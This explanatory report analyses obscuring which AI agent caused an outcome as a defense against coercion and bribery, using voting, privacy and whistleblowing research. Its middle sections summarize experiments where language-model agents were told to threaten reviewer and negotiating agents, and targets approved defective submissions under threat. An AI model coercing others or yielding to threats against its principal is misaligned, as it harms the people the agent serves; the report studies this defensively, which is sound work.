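# Hiding which AI agent caused an outcome: random noise, delays, decoys and pooling as defenses against coercion

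## Why would anyone want to hide which AI agent caused an outcome?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that acts on someone's behalf. Companies and private users let agents make decisions that matter to outsiders, such as which supplier gets an order, whether code goes live, or when two people meet. An outsider who cares about the decision can argue with the agent, threaten harm or offer a reward. One family of defenses keeps the outsider from checking whether a threat or offer worked, though the outsider can still make one. If outsiders can't tell from the result which agent acted or what it chose, someone who has threatened to punish disobedience doesn't know when to punish.

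Suppose a purchasing agent chooses between bids for a company. The company is the agent's *legitimate principal*, the person or organization entitled to direct and oversee it. One bidder has a worse offer than its rivals and tells the agent that it will inflict a loss of 100 on the company, perhaps through a smear campaign, unless it wins. Obeying would cost the company 10, the gap between this bid and the best one. The bidder is a *coercer*, someone with no right to direct the agent who threatens harm unless it acts as told. If the bidder offered a reward for the contract instead, it would be a *briber*. The bidder sees only who wins and when, not the agent's logs or instructions.

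Suppose the bidder always punishes a loss and never punishes a win. An agent that cares only about its principal's costs then compares 10 with 100 and gives in. The threat has this force only because the bidder can treat obedience and refusal differently. If it had to decide on the punishment without learning anything about the agent's choice, the chance of losing 100 would be the same either way, obeying would add a cost of 10 for nothing, and the agent would do better to take the best bid. (Something short of total ignorance will do, and how far short depends on the ratio of 10 to 100.)

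### Proofs that anyone could have faked

Election designers have dealt with coercers for much longer than AI developers have. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (Keeler and Smyth, 2026) recounts that political parties could once print their own ballot papers, and the size and style of the paper revealed the vote. The Australian colonies changed this in 1856 by making all ballots identical and having people mark them alone in a booth. Online voting removes the booth, and a system that lets voters check that their votes arrived may also give them a receipt. *E-Vote Your Conscience* (2024) mentions an abusive partner who demands to see it.

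In 2005 the cryptographers Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson proposed fake credentials to protect voters from coercion. A credential is the secret code a voter uses to cast a ballot. Each voter has a real one and can make fake ones that look the same, as do the ballots cast with them. The counting procedure removes the fake ballots without revealing which ones they were. A voter under pressure can use a fake credential to vote as told, or hand it over, and cast the real vote later in private.

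The voter still has to know for certain which credential is real, but must not be able to prove it to anyone else. *TRIP* (Merino, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) achieves both through the order in which a kiosk prints codes. The voter enters a booth at the registrar's office without a phone. To make the real credential, the kiosk prints a first code, which commits it to a claim. The voter then picks an envelope at random from a stack and scans it, and the random number on the envelope serves as a challenge. The kiosk prints its answer only after the scan, so a dishonest kiosk would have had to guess the number in advance. For a fake credential, the voter scans the envelope first. The kiosk then has the challenge before it commits to anything, so it can print all the codes in one pass and make a false claim check out. The two slips of paper look alike afterwards, so a coercer who gets only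 the paper can't tell which is real, while the voter knows from having watched the printing.

An AI agent could use the same trick. A *deniable proof* is evidence of compliance that convinces only its intended recipient, because the agent could have faked it for anyone else. The purchasing agent could prove to the company that it had ranked the bids honestly, while a bidder who demanded a copy of the ranking would get a document that the agent could have made up.

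In voting, the doubts about fake credentials are more about whether people can use them than about the mathematics. Merino and colleagues had 41 doctoral students try their registration booth, and 42.5% of them graded its usability B or higher. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) rates fake credentials and similar methods as partial solutions at best, largely because they are hard to use. This objection probably matters less for AI agents, since software would have little trouble keeping track of which credentials are real.

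### When the result is public

The bidder in the example never needed a proof. It reads the award notice.

The standard definition of coercion resistance doesn't cover what the election result itself reveals. *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias, 2026) uses a version with two conditions. The voter must have a strategy for evading the coercer that succeeds with overwhelming probability, and the coercer must be unable to distinguish evasion from obedience any better than the election result alone allows. With ten thousand voters, the result usually reveals almost nothing about any one of them. A purchasing award is an election with a single voter, so a protocol could meet both conditions and the bidder would still learn from the result what the agent chose.

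Elections also involve acts that a coercer may want to monitor, such as registering and casting a ballot, and some voting schemes have failed to hide them. *An Epistemic Approach to Coercion-Resistance for Electronic Voting Protocols* (2009) describes an attack on Civitas, a voting system built on fake credentials. The coercer orders a voter not to register and has a dishonest registration official report who did. A fake credential doesn't help this voter, because the coercer is watching for registration itself. Qiao and colleagues found a related weakness in Loki, a 2024 protocol in which a server adds dummy ballots to each voter's record so that outsiders cannot tell when the voter has really voted. A coercer who orders someone not to vote can still tell whether they obeyed, because of how Loki sets the distribution of its dummy ballots.

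Everything an outsider can see of an action's results, including its timing and side effects, is the *observed outcome*. *Attribution* is the step from there to a conclusion about which agent acted and what it chose. Four defenses try to spoil that step:

- Random noise alters the outcome, or the report of it, by a known rule, so that the bidder sometimes loses although the agent obeyed and sometimes wins although it refused.
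- Random delay puts an unpredictable gap between an action and its visible effect, so that the bidder cannot match an award to the threat that came before it.
- Decoys are actions with no intended effect that an observer cannot tell from real ones, such as dummy orders among genuine ones.
- Pooling lets outsiders see only the combined effect of a group of actors, as an election does.

No published study appears to have tested any of these defenses on AI agents under threat or bribery. The evidence comes mostly from voting, whistleblowing and anonymous communication, where people were the ones under pressure, and it applies to AI agents only to the extent that the situations are similar. All four defenses also tend to make it harder for the company to see how its agent chose, which it has every right to know.

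### Do AI agents give in to threats?

Hiding which agent caused an outcome is a worthwhile defense against coercion only if agents respond to threats. The most direct evidence on this comes from experiments run in late August and early September 2026. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, paired language-model agents and measured how often one could influence the other by persuasion, deception or coercion. They used six models as influencers and three as targets, and collected more than 52,000 usable transcripts across the four settings that included coercion.

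In three of those settings, the target was a reviewer that checked a product feature against European privacy law, a software release for security flaws, or a scientific report against its preregistered plan. Each submission had a real defect that warranted rejection, and without pressure the reviewers approved only about 8% of them. For the coercion runs, Smith and colleagues told the influencer to use coercive threats and gave it office tools that it could use to cause harm. It could file delay reports against the reviewer, or flag an early-career scientist, whose tenure depended on the paper, to the consortium in charge. The reviewer received an alert whenever the influencer used such a tool against it, which made further threats credible.

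Smith and colleagues report that approvals rose by about 15 percentage points in runs where the influencer expressed a threat and kept to its other instructions. Across all runs in which the influencer was instructed to coerce, including those where it did not comply, the rise was about 6 points. Refusals explain much of the gap. Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined to coerce in 95% of its runs as influencer in these three settings.

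| Setting | Change in approvals where the influencer made a threat (percentage points) | Change across all runs with the instruction to coerce (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy review | +0.5 | −0.7 |
| Code review | +30.2 | +13.9 |
| Scientific report review | +30.6 | +8.6 |
| All three | +15.0 | +5.7 |

The higher pooled figure is probably an overestimate. Sorting runs by what the influencer did means comparing groups that differ in other ways. Runs under pressure also continued after a rejection, for up to eight turns, while ordinary runs ended with the reviewer's first decision, so a reviewer under threat had more chances to change its decision. When Smith and colleagues instead used the random assignment of instructions to estimate the effect of a threat, they got 9.5 points, and about 6 after allowing for influences other than the threat.

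The differences between settings are harder to explain. Threats worked on the code reviewers, even though their policy stated that business pressure had no bearing on how serious a flaw was. Threats had no detectable effect on the privacy reviewers, whose instructions left the most room for judgment and who would therefore have seemed easier to sway.

It's also unclear whether the threats caused the approvals. In the approvals that followed a threat, Smith and colleagues found 71 sentences mentioning the threat or its consequences, and none gave it as a reason to approve. Of 943 such approvals, 99.7% came either at the reviewer's first reply or after the influencer had also argued its case. Claude Opus 4.6, which almost never threatened in these settings, won approval as often as Kimi K2.6, which threatened in 98% of its runs. When reviewers rejected a submission after a threat, they named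 the coercion 80% of the time and usually added that it had no bearing on the assessment. Perhaps the arguments persuaded the reviewers and the threats had no effect. Smith and colleagues also suggest that the threats may have worked, with the arguments giving reviewers a respectable way to back down, as happens in disputes between states. The transcripts can't show which explanation is right, because a language model's stated reasons are weak evidence of what caused its decision.

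The fourth setting looks more like the purchasing example, since neither side had authority over the other. Two assistants negotiated a meeting time for their users, and one of them could file damaging reports about the other or its user. The coercing assistant got its preferred slot in 53.5% of runs, compared with 2.7% in ordinary negotiations, but 44.7% of runs ended with no meeting at all. Results varied widely by target model. Gemma 4 accepted the coercing assistant's slot in 79% of runs and GPT-5.4 mini in 73%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted it in 13% and let the negotiation end without a meeting in 83%. Some of this may be a response to the coercing assistant's stubbornness rather than to fear, because its instructions also forbade it to settle for any other slot.

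In all four settings, the influencer could see what the target had decided. The experiments therefore show how agents behave when obedience is fully visible, the situation the four defenses are meant to end. None of the experiments included bribes.

### Training the agent instead

A developer could also leave the outcome visible and change how the agent responds to threats. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested one way of doing this in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. A surrogate goal is an extra concern that the principal gives its agent so that threats target something harmless. For example, the company could make its purchasing agent mind the bidder burning its own money exactly as much as it minds a smear campaign costing the bidder the same amount. Threatening to burn money would then be as likely to win the bidder the contract as threatening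 a smear campaign. If the agent refuses and the bidder burns the money, the company loses nothing.

For a surrogate goal to work, the agent has to treat a threat to burn money like an ordinary threat. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless one, such as a threat to spend the sum on pineapple pizzas. They compared four methods. The first was a plain prompt explaining the idea, and the second was fine-tuning (further training on examples). The third used three separate queries, in which the model first decided whether a scenario contained a money-burning threat, then rewrote it as the ordinary threat it stood for, and finally answered the rewritten version in a fresh context with no mention of surrogate goals. The fourth added fine-tuning for the rewriting step.

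Fine-tuning and the three-query method made the models respond similarly to the two kinds of threat, while the plain prompt did much worse. The three-query method also had the mildest side effects. In situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it shifted the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5%, compared with about 9% for the fine-tuned models.

With a surrogate goal, a failed threat does the company little harm, but the agent is as likely to give in as before, so the worse bid can still win. The experiments offer mostly incidental evidence about giving in. In preliminary runs, some models seemed inclined never to yield, and Oesterheld and colleagues had to rewrite their prompt to get varied behavior. Even strong models often yielded to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. These models were of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation, so the rates are out of date. But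 the prompt shifted them easily, which means that whoever writes an agent's instructions has some influence over whether it yields.

An agent that reliably ignored threats would not need to hide which outcomes it caused. If it picks the same bid with or without a threat, a bidder gains nothing by threatening it, even if the bidder can see the award clearly. Such an agent would rather have its refusals seen, so that the next bidder doesn't threaten it. The same is true of an agent that rewards can't influence.

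But the bidder has to believe that the agent is indifferent. Otherwise it may threaten anyway and carry out the threat, and the company loses 100 to save 10. Oesterheld and colleagues see an advantage in surrogate goals over a commitment never to give in, because surrogate goals do not leave the threatening side worse off. The indifference also has to hold nearly every time, and the scheduling results show that it doesn't yet. The firmest of the three targets still gave way in about one run in eight, and the other two gave way in most, so a bidder facing agents like these has good reason to try a threat. Ambiguity requires less of the agent, which can care about losing 100 as much as ever, provided that obeying does little to make that loss less likely.

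## How much ambiguity defeats a threat or a bribe?

A threat may still work when the outsider making it can observe the outcome only imperfectly. Suppose the company in the purchasing example stops issuing award notices and buys through a distributor that serves many other customers. The company's agent still decides which product the company gets. The bidder now sees only whether its sales through the distributor rose that month, which also depends on the other customers' orders.

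| | Sales rise | Sales don't rise |
|---|---|---|
| Agent obeys | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Agent refuses | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The chance of a rise is 0.9 if the agent obeys and 0.1 if it refuses. The difference, 0.8, is the *distinguishability* of its choice, or d. In general, d is the most that the agent's choice can change the probability of any event the observer can see. Statisticians call it total variation distance. It ranges from 0, when the observer learns nothing about the choice from the outcome, to 1, when the observer can be certain of it. If the distributor had many more customers, the chance of a rise might be 0.6 after obedience and 0.5 after refusal, and d would be 0.1.

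"Anything" includes details that nobody meant to reveal. For example, sales might rise in half of all months whatever the agent does, but rise in the first week 40% of the time after it obeys and 10% of the time after it refuses. Then d would be 0 for a bidder who sees only the monthly totals, and at least 0.3 for one who sees weekly figures.

*Picture the Epsilon* (2026), a paper on privacy guarantees for images, gives an equivalent definition of d as 1 minus the smallest possible sum of two error rates. If the chance of a rise is 0.6 when the agent obeys and 0.5 when it refuses, a bidder who treats every rise as a sign of obedience will wrongly suspect an obedient agent 40% of the time and wrongly clear a disobedient one 50% of the time. These rates add up to 0.9, the lowest total any rule can achieve, so d is 0.1. If the bidder thought obedience and refusal equally likely beforehand, it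 would guess right 55% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss.

### When does a threat work?

Suppose the bidder threatens a loss of L if certain outcomes occur, and obeying costs the company c. Let a be the probability of those outcomes if the agent obeys, and r their probability if it refuses. The agent expects to lose c + aL by obeying and rL by refusing, so obeying is worthwhile only if (r − a)L is at least c. The bidder can choose which outcomes to punish, but no choice makes r − a larger than d, since d is the largest such difference there is. A threat can therefore move the agent only if

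d × L ≥ c.

In the purchasing example L is 100 and c is 10, so d has to fall below 0.1. (At exactly 0.1 the agent would be indifferent.)

With a public award, where d is 1, a threat of 10 would have been enough. The bidder needs 12.5 when d is 0.8, 100 when it is 0.1, and 1,000 when it is 0.01. Ambiguity means the bidder must make a larger threat, but a large enough threat still works, so a company that doesn't know how much harm a bidder could do can't be sure that a d of 0.1 is low enough.

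This condition comes from arithmetic done for this report, not from a published result. It assumes that the agent believes the threat and weighs losses by their probability, which language models may not do. The influencer always saw the target's decision in the experiments by Smith and colleagues, so those experiments can't show whether models would resist more as d fell. The condition also covers only one observation, but a bidder who watches many purchases gathers more evidence.

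A low d also makes a threat expensive to carry out. Suppose sales rise with probability 0.6 if the agent obeys and 0.5 if it doesn't. A bidder who punishes whenever sales fail to rise will punish an obedient agent 40% of the time and a disobedient one 50% of the time. If the punishment is a smear campaign that costs money, the bidder spends nearly as much on an agent that obeys as on one that doesn't.

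### What does a bribe cost?

Now let the bidder offer a reward, which the agent values in the same units as its principal's costs. The bidder pays when a particular outcome occurs, with probability p1 if the agent obeys and p0 if it refuses. Obeying is worthwhile if (p1 − p0) times the reward is at least c, so the smallest reward that works is c/(p1 − p0). The bidder pays it with probability p1, which makes the expected payment at least

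c × p1/(p1 − p0).

The table applies this to the purchasing agent, whose cost of obeying is 10. These figures are original arithmetic too.

| Chance of the rewarded outcome: obeys / refuses | d | Smallest reward that works | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.8 | 12.5 | 11.25 |
| 0.6 / 0.5 | 0.1 | 100 | 60 |
| 0.05 / 0 | 0.05 | 200 | 10 |

Suppose the bidder wins the sale with probability 0.6 if the agent obeys and 0.5 if it refuses. A bribe paid only when the bidder wins must then average at least six times what obedience costs the agent, because the bidder also pays in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. A bidder who stands to make 50 from the sale would offer a bribe if the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, but not if they were 0.6 and 0.5.

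The last row has the lowest d in the table, yet the bribe costs no more than it would under full visibility, because the bidder pays rarely and the rewarded outcome never happens unless the agent obeys. Lowering d is enough to defeat a threat of limited size, but whether it defeats a bribe also depends on the ratio of p1 to p0.

A briber can also cut its costs by taking a deposit. Suppose the agent puts up 50, gets it back with another 50 if sales rise, and forfeits it if they don't. If the agent's cooperation raises the chance of a sales rise from 0.5 to 0.6, the outcome still makes a difference of 100 to the agent, but the briber's expected payment drops from 60 to 10. Threats and rewards combine in the same way. The agent's incentive is d times the whole gap between its treatment after a good outcome and after a bad one, so a briber who can inflict a loss of 50 after a bad outcome needs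 to offer only 50 after a good one.

The closest published model, in *B-Privacy* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2025), concerns vote buying in decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), online bodies whose members usually vote in proportion to the tokens they hold. The briber can't see individual ballots, so it promises to pay if the published tally meets some condition. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that the briber does best by paying on every result that obedience makes more likely. Obeying then raises the voter's chance of payment by exactly d. They also define a voter's plausible deniability, roughly how far a result leaves both possible votes believable, and prove that its average is 1 − d.

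### Which evidence helps a briber?

A briber who can't see the agent's choice has the same problem as an employer who can't see how hard an employee works. *Moral Hazard and Observability* (Holmström, 1979) analyzes the employer's problem and derives a necessary and sufficient condition for additional imperfect information to improve a contract. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016) restates this condition as the informativeness principle, which holds that an additional signal is valuable if and only if it provides information about what the agent did that the existing signals don't.

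Holmström points out that even a very noisy signal lets an employer write a slightly better contract. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* shows that this principle can fail where Holmström's original mathematical method doesn't apply, but only for exceptional combinations of parameters. So a company can't assume that a clue such as the hour an order arrives is harmless just because it is weak.

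A company can also use the principle to decide what it can safely reveal. In Holmström's insurance example, precautions affect whether a burglary happens but not how much the burglar takes. The insurer should make the customer bear a fixed amount of each loss, whatever its size, because the size adds no information about precautions. Similarly, if the purchasing agent's choice affects whether sales rise but not by how much, a bidder who knows that sales rose learns nothing more about the choice when the company publishes the size of the rise.

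Information about other causes, however, can raise d even if the agent reveals nothing. Employers can learn more about one worker by comparing the result with those of others who faced the same market, which filters out luck. Similarly, a bidder who finds out what the distributor's other customers ordered can subtract their orders from the total, which brings d back up to 1.

Holmström also describes a case in which the employer can enforce the ideal level of effort despite the noise. Output is effort plus a random amount between 0 and 1, so any output below the agreed effort level proves that the worker slacked. The employer threatens a severe punishment only for output below that level, so a diligent worker is never punished. A coercer can likewise exploit any outcome that occurs only after refusal. If such an outcome follows 5% of refusals, the bidder must threaten harm of 200 to make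 the purchasing agent comply. A bidder capable of that much harm has little reason not to make the threat, because it will never have to carry it out against an agent that obeys.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, a standard guarantee for releasing statistics about people, limits these ratios. A procedure meets the guarantee at level epsilon (ε) if changing one person's data never multiplies the probability of any output by more than e^ε, where e is about 2.718. A smaller ε means more privacy. Here, the only data is the agent's choice, and the output is whatever the outsider sees.

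The guarantee also puts a ceiling on d. Take the event for which obedience and refusal differ most, with probabilities p1 and p0. The guarantee keeps p1 to at most e^ε times p0. It also keeps the chance that the event fails to happen after refusal, 1 − p0, to at most e^ε times 1 − p1. The gap between p1 and p0 is widest when both limits bind, which puts p1 at e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and p0 at 1/(e^ε + 1). So d can be at most

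(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1),

the bound given in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013). For the bribe, the limit on the ratio means that the expected payment is at least c/(1 − e^−ε). The table below applies both bounds to the purchasing agent; its last two columns are original arithmetic.

| ε | Highest possible d | Smallest threat that could work | Smallest expected payment for a bribe |
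|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 200 | 105 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 100 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 41 | 25 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 22 | 16 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 13 | 12 |

Meeting the target of 0.1 requires an ε of about 0.2. Breckenridge and colleagues derive a looser bound, 1 − e^−ε, for a vote tally with random noise added. At an ε of 0.2, their bound allows a d of 0.18.

A small ε implies a small d, but *Picture the Epsilon* notes that a small d doesn't prove differential privacy. An outcome that occurs 5% of the time after obedience and never after refusal has a d of 0.05, but the ratio of the two probabilities is infinite, so no finite ε covers it. A designer worried about bribes should therefore require a small ε, which rules out such giveaway outcomes. A small d is enough for a designer worried only about threats up to a known size. *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* (2023) adds a limit on total variation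 to the usual differential privacy guarantee, so a designer can specify both.

### Coercion resistance in voting

Election researchers have a measure much like d, called delta. It limits how much better than chance a coercer can tell whether a voter obeyed fully or used a method of evasion, called the counter-strategy, as Küsters and Müller explain in *Cryptographic Security Analysis of E-voting Systems* (2017). Delta comes from the definition of coercion resistance by Küsters, Truderung and Vogt (2012), which Qiao and colleagues applied to the voting protocol Loki.

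Delta is never quite zero. If every vote goes to one candidate, a coercer who demanded a vote for another knows that the voter disobeyed.

Delta is a version of d that compares obedience with the best available disguise rather than with ordinary behavior. This can make coercion resistance much better than everyday privacy would suggest. Küsters and Müller imagine an election in which half the voters announce how they voted. Privacy is poor because an observer learns many votes for certain, but a coerced voter can lie in the announcement. An AI agent whose principal allows it to mislead coercers has the same advantage over one that must report truthfully to everyone.

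A coercer can also weaken the defense by choosing an instruction that makes obedience easier to detect. Küsters and Müller describe a variant of ThreeBallot, a paper system in which each vote consists of three ballots. If honest voters always fill them in according to a fixed pattern, the published ballots reveal nothing beyond the result. But a coercer can demand a pattern that the rules allow and honest voters never use, then count the published ballots to see whether the voter obeyed. A bidder could likewise tell the purchasing agent to order 137 units instead of the usual 100. A company that calculated d from the agent's normal purchases would miss this. It needs the highest d that any instruction the coercer might give would produce.

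Coercers can check whether a Loki voter abstained as ordered, and Qiao and colleagues found that the voter's strategy for evading coercion doesn't reliably work. Loki lets people vote repeatedly and has to distinguish free ballots from coerced ones. To mark a ballot as free, the voter attaches an encrypted list of which of their earlier ballots were free, and under coercion they attach a false list. But a coercer can guess the true list and cast one ballot for each guess. Qiao and colleagues modeled the attack using voting patterns from Estonia's 2021 local election, in which about 95% of online voters voted only once. With records that short, a coercer who had time for at least three attempts would control the counted vote at least 80% of the time.

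The attack on people told not to vote exploits a giveaway outcome. The server adds at least one dummy ballot to every record, so a record with a single ballot shows that the voter stayed away. Loki's designers wanted the server to imitate real voters, which on the Estonian figures means adding exactly one dummy about 95% of the time. An obedient abstainer would therefore have a one-ballot record about 95% of the time, and someone who secretly voted would almost never have one. That implies a d of about 0.95, a calculation that isn't in the paper. (The paper itself states delta as the coercer's chance of guessing correctly, so that a half means no information. On that scale a d of 0.1 is 0.55.)

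Qiao and colleagues repair the protocol by giving each voter a random secret at registration and having the server add a dummy ballot whenever a voter casts nothing during a fixed interval. Every record then has the same length, so the length doesn't reveal whether the voter voted.

### Ambiguity and influence

The calculations for threats and bribes so far assume that the company always loses 10 by obeying. This is true in the distributor arrangement, because the company still gets whatever the agent picks, but not if the company returns to public awards and tries to create ambiguity there.

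When one agent alone decides a yes-or-no outcome that everyone can see, d equals the agent's influence over it, because both are the difference that its choice makes to the probability of "yes". The company can lower d only by making the award depend less on the agent. Suppose it holds a weighted lottery, in which the bidder wins 55% of the time if the agent picks it and 45% of the time if not. This lowers d to 0.1, but it also gives the agent less reason to resist. Picking the worse bid adds only 0.1 to the chance of losing 10, an expected loss of 1, and cuts the expected harm from the threat by 10, so the agent gives in. Adding more noise doesn't help, because it reduces the expected loss from obeying and the benefit by the same proportion. Any threat above 10 keeps working until d reaches 0, when the agent no longer has any influence over the award.

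The lottery makes the threat less rewarding for the bidder. An obedient agent raises the bidder's chance of winning the contract by only 10 percentage points, and the bidder has to punish that agent 45% of the time. But the company gets the worse bid in 45% of its purchases even when nobody is threatening it.

The target of 0.1 applies to an agent with full influence over what its principal gets. For an agent with less influence, d has to fall below a tenth of that influence. This calculation for threats is also original, but Breckenridge and colleagues find the same relationship for bribes. In their model, a voter sells if d times the bribe is at least the voter's influence on the result, called *pivotality*, times what the voter has at stake. If every ballot is public, d is 1, and a voter who is very unlikely to decide the vote will sell for a small bribe. If the DAO publishes only the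 winner, d falls to the level of pivotality, and the bribe has to match the voter's whole stake. For a voter who holds a majority of the tokens, d and pivotality are both 1 under either rule, so secrecy makes no difference.

Such voters are common. Breckenridge and colleagues took 3,582 past proposals from 30 DAOs and simulated how much a briber would have to spend to reverse each result with 90% probability. They had to assume how strongly voters felt, so the ratios in their results are more meaningful than the amounts. One rule they tried adds random noise to the tally, usually within 10% of the total vote, but the announced winner is always the true one.

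| What the DAO publishes | Cost of bribery relative to public ballots, all proposals | Proposals where at least five voters would have to switch to change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Winner and noisy tally | 1.5 times | 4.1 times |
| Winner only | 2.9 times | 14.2 times |

Only 649 of the proposals fall in the right-hand column. In one DAO, Balancer, a single voter controlled more than half the votes on almost every yes-or-no proposal, and no way of publishing the result protected that voter. A purchasing agent acting alone is equally unprotected.

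A company can hide its agent's choice without weakening it in two ways. It can blur the record, as the DAO does when it adds noise to the tally but leaves the decision alone, or it can rely on other sources of variation to mask the agent's effect, as the distributor's other customers do. In the purchasing example, blurring the record has limited use because a bidder will usually know whether it won the contract, whatever the company publishes. Other customers can hide an order only if it is small compared with the normal swings in the distributor's sales, so they might protect a routine purchase but not one that would double the bidder's revenue.

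## Can random noise protect someone who reports wrongdoing?

Economists have closely studied deliberate noise in whistleblowing, where a manager who has done something wrong threatens to punish anyone who reports it. The witness is in much the same position as the purchasing agent, since staying silent means obeying the manager and complaining means refusing. The manager may never see the complaint, but will notice if the employer opens an investigation. An AI agent that can alert its company to a threat faces a similar problem, because whoever made the threat can watch what the company does next.

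### Why investigate without a complaint?

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, model this as a game between a principal, an agent who may be corrupt, and a monitor who knows whether the agent is corrupt. In a workplace these are the employer, the manager and the witness. The game runs in four steps:

1. The employer commits to two probabilities: how often it will intervene after a complaint, and how often it will intervene without one.
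2. The manager decides whether to be corrupt and tells the witness how harshly they will retaliate if an intervention follows. This threat is binding.
3. The witness complains or stays silent.
4. The employer intervenes or doesn't, and the manager carries out whatever they threatened.

Suppose the policy is to intervene after every complaint and never otherwise, which would be ideal if witnesses always told the truth. Any intervention then proves that the witness complained, so the manager can silence the witness with a severe threat and never have to carry it out.

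If the employer sometimes intervenes without a complaint, the manager will sometimes have to punish a witness who obeyed and stayed silent. Retaliation also harms the manager, perhaps through legal trouble or the loss of a useful worker, so the manager can no longer threaten witnesses without risk.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel illustrate this with a numerical example. Corruption is worth 5 to the manager. An intervention lowers a corrupt manager's payoff by 10 and doesn't affect an honest manager's. Each unit of harm the manager inflicts on the witness lowers the manager's payoff by 20. An intervention against a corrupt manager is worth 4 to a witness who complained and 1 to a witness who didn't. With these numbers, their formulas imply that the employer should intervene after 50% of complaints and about 5% of the time when there is no complaint.

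A corrupt manager then has two options. They can let the witness complain and face a 50% chance of losing 10, an expected loss of 5. Or they can silence the witness, which takes a threat of about 4.3 units of harm and still leaves a 5% chance of an intervention. In that case the manager would lose 10 plus another 87 for the retaliation, so the expected loss is again about 5. Either loss cancels the gain from corruption, so the manager has no reason to be corrupt.

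Ignoring half of all complaints lets the employer investigate half as many honest managers. If it acted on every complaint, it would also have to intervene about 10% of the time without one, or managers could easily use threats again. The lower rates of intervention already deter corruption.

### Why the ratio matters

In this model, the witness's decision depends on the ratio of the two intervention rates, which is about 10 to 1 in the example. Suppose the employer cuts both rates by a factor of ten, to 5% and 0.5%. The distinguishability d of the witness's choice drops from about 0.45 to 0.045, well under the target of 0.1 for the purchasing agent. But the witness is no more willing to complain, because the intervention that made complaining worthwhile has become less likely along with retaliation. The weighted lottery for awarding contracts failed in the same way.

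Chassang and Padró i Miquel therefore suggest that an employer start with a ratio low enough that witnesses complain, even if it rarely intervenes. It can then increase both rates by the same factor until corruption is no longer worthwhile.

Scaling up in this way also helps the employer find out how much corruption there is. Few complaints could mean that managers are honest or that they have frightened everyone. Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove that any complaint rate observed under a single policy is compatible with any level of corruption from 0 to 100%. But if the employer raises both rates in proportion, complaints against a manager change only if the manager's conduct changes, which can only be from corrupt to honest. If the share of witnesses complaining then falls from 30% to 10%, at least 20% of managers must have stopped being corrupt.

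This inference holds even if some witnesses are malicious and want an honest manager investigated, but it can fail if the employer also changes the ratio. A lower ratio gives malicious witnesses more protection too, so complaints can fall while corruption rises. Intervening more often without a complaint can also backfire when investigations hurt honest managers, because it makes honesty less attractive.

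### Noise in the answers

An employer may struggle to convince anyone that it will investigate people at random. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest adding the noise to complaints before they reach the employer. This is a form of *garbling*, which means randomly altering a report, or the response to it, by a known rule. Suppose a survey system records a fifth of all "no" answers as "yes", and the employer acts on a fixed share of recorded complaints. An intervention is then five times as likely after a real complaint as after a "no", whatever that share is. In the numerical example, a garbling rate of just over 10% would be enough to keep witnesses reporting.

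Survey researchers have used a similar method since 1965, when Warner proposed *randomized response*. In one version, the respondent secretly rolls a die, says "yes" on a 1 or 2 regardless of the truth, and answers honestly on any other number. A "yes" therefore doesn't prove that the respondent's true answer is yes. But the respondent controls the noise, and a frightened respondent can say "no" whatever the die shows. If everyone whose true answer is no does this, only people whose true answer is yes still say "yes", and they lose their protection.

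With *hard garbling*, the survey system adds the noise, so respondents can't leave it out. *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024) compared hard garbling, randomized response and direct questions in laboratory experiments. The paper's theory predicted that randomized response would do no better than direct questions when people fear retaliation. Hard garbling outperformed direct questions, as predicted, but randomized response worked better than expected. False accusations also introduced a small, persistent bias into the estimated effects.

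### The Bangladesh experiment

In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) tested hard garbling at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Interviewers phoned 2,245 workers at two plants outside working hours and asked whether their direct supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year. Some workers got direct questions. For others, the system recorded a "yes" for one answer in five, whatever the worker said, and the interviewer explained this beforehand.

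The experiment tested two other ways of making workers feel safe. In some interviews, the interviewer first built rapport by chatting about family and hobbies, briefly or at greater length. In some, the interviewer didn't ask for the worker's production team or supervisor. Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned workers to nine combinations of these methods. They later dropped 101 interviews by one interviewer who had entered the answers incorrectly, and one interview with a worker under 18.

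The first row of the table shows the share of workers in the control group who reported harassment. The other rows show the difference from that group in percentage points, after correcting for the automatic "yes" answers.

| Version of the survey | Threats | Physical harassment | Sexual harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions (control group) | 9.9% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Direct, short rapport | −3.1 | −0.7 | +1.6 |
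| Direct, long rapport | −1.5 | +0.9 | +4.1 |
| Direct, no team or supervisor | −1.6 | +1.2 | +0.4 |
| Direct, no team or supervisor, short rapport | −3.4 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Garbled | −0.3 | +4.9 | +4.5 |
| Garbled, short rapport | +1.8 | +0.5 | +3.0 |
| Garbled, long rapport | +6.1 | +2.4 | +7.8 |
| Garbled, no team or supervisor, short rapport | +6.5 | +7.9 | +8.7 |

The estimates for individual garbled versions are imprecise, with standard errors of roughly 2.5 to 5 percentage points. Across all versions, garbling raised reports of threats by 4.5 percentage points (45% more than in the control group), physical harassment by 4.4 (290%) and sexual harassment by 4.8 (271%). Neither building rapport nor leaving out the team and supervisor had a clear effect on any of the three. The last row suggests they may help in combination with garbling, but the evidence is statistically significant only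 for threats.

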